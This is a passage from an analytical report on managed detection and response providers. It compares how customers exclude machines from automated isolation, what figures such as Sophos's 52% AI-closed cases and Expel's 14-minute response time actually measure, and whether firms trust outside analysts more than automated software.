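Most of these providers let customers exempt particular computers or accounts from response actions. Rapid7's *Eligibility Requirements* allow up to 1,000 excluded computers and 1,000 excluded users. Rapid7 gives the domain controller as an example of a machine that shouldn't be treated like a typical one. A company could also exclude its chief executive's account or a service account that handles payments. The freight company has only 860 computers, so it could exclude them all and still report that it had Active Response switched on.

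Expel's customers can exempt a server from isolation but still let analysts stop processes on it. This suits a machine that must stay online, since stopping one malicious program may leave everything else running. However, exempted actions have to wait for the customer's staff.

Red Canary's automation affects only computers that the customer has enrolled, instead of every computer not on an exclusion list. If the customer forgets to enroll a payroll server, it gets no automatic containment, but it also avoids the mistaken isolation that could follow if it were left off an exclusion list. Red Canary's *Request Remediation* mentions that customers have left some endpoints untagged because of concerns about isolation, but not how many.

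Providers are sometimes more cautious than their customers. Red Canary won't perform this service on Linux because Linux systems vary widely, most of them are operationally important, and its engineers would need detailed knowledge of the customer's environment. By contrast, Field Effect's *Response Policies* describes a policy suited to most environments that includes isolating compromised servers and automatically locking high-risk cloud accounts.

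### What the providers' figures count

These providers' figures here don't show what share of customers have authorized isolation or account disabling in advance, or what share of incidents the providers contained without contacting the customer. Sophos has 40,000 MDR customers, but its announcement of a year's results didn't break that number down by response mode.

Sophos reported that AI closed 52% of MDR cases without human intervention. But the contract terms allow a case to close with no response action, so the 52% could include many cases in which nothing was contained. For cases that AI is allowed to resolve, Sophos reports 89 seconds from case creation to a fully automated response. The terms count notifying the customer as a response action, so some of those responses may have been only notifications if the announcement uses "response" in the same way.

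Montenegro (2026), in *Does Sophos’ Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?*, asks how often Sophos's containment actions are false positives. A customer choosing between Authorize and Collaborate would need that rate more than the 89-second figure.

Kaspersky gives fuller counts, but they don't include how many of its recommendations customers approved, so they don't show how often customers agree when an analyst asks first. In 2025, its service generated about 400,000 alerts. AI resolved more than 95,000 of them, analysts handled about 300,000, and Kaspersky reported about 21,000 incidents to customers.

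Expel's figures are mainly about speed. *We stop threats before they stop you* advertises an average response time of 14 minutes for high-severity and critical incidents with auto remediation, 87% less than without it. If the comparison covers similar incidents, the average without auto remediation would be about 108 minutes (14 ÷ 0.13). An analyst still makes the decision in the 14-minute cases, so most of the delay would come from handing the work to the customer rather than from human decision-making. But customers who enable auto remediation may also be better organized in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

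In a March 2026 checklist, Expel (2026) urged customers to enable its automatic disabling of AWS access keys, which implies that some had not yet done so.

Counting isolations would badly underestimate how many customers allow them. In its annual threat report, Expel (2026) gives a median of three incidents per customer in 2025. Attacks on computers and servers made up 29% of incidents, so a typical customer might have had only about one incident that year where isolation was relevant.

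*The Changing Role of Managed Detection and Response (MDR) Providers* (2025), a survey by the analyst firm Enterprise Strategy Group, provides the only figure on willingness. It reports that 70% of organizations "will allow" MDR providers to take response actions using fully automated, AI-driven technology. The survey covered 400 decision-makers in the US and Canada who evaluate or buy MDR services. If all of them answered, the standard error is 2.3 points, but the wording is a bigger limitation because "will allow" describes an intention and the published figure doesn't specify which actions respondents had in mind.

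### Whether customers trust an outside analyst more than software

If companies that refuse automatic isolation readily let an outside analyst isolate the same computers, they probably object to software making the decision alone, not to isolation itself. The permission models make this plausible, and Expel and Rapid7 both stress that analysts validate a threat before acting, presumably because this reassures customers.

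But companies may authorize an analyst to act simply because their own staff can't always be reached. Secureworks gives this as one reason it recommends Proactive Response. A company with nobody awake at 3 a.m. might accept software just as readily as an analyst, since the alternative is to wait until morning.

The 70% in the Enterprise Strategy Group survey is also evidence that most MDR buyers don't object in principle to software making decisions without a person. Perhaps they expect the provider's analysts to catch its mistakes. In Darktrace's survey, only 14% said AI can act independently in their own SOC. The gap doesn't prove that companies trust a provider's AI more than their own, because the samples differ and the 70% refers to an intention, while the 14% refers to current practice.

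Exclusion lists suggest that customers object to the action itself on some machines. A customer that exempts a server from Expel's host containment is refusing isolation even after an analyst has confirmed the threat. The cost rule can account both for this and for refusing only automated action. In the earlier invented example, disabling a payment account was worthwhile only above 67% confidence. If the software's alerts about the account are right half the time and an analyst's confirmation raises that to 90%, the company should let an analyst disable the account but not let the software do so. If a mistake would cost $2 million instead of $200,000, the threshold rises to 95%, and the company should allow neither.

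The available figures can't show how common each kind of refusal is, because none covers the same customer's settings for both software and analysts. Expel works through its customers' own EDR tools, so with their permission it could count how many customers that have turned off automatic isolation in those tools let its analysts isolate the same computers.
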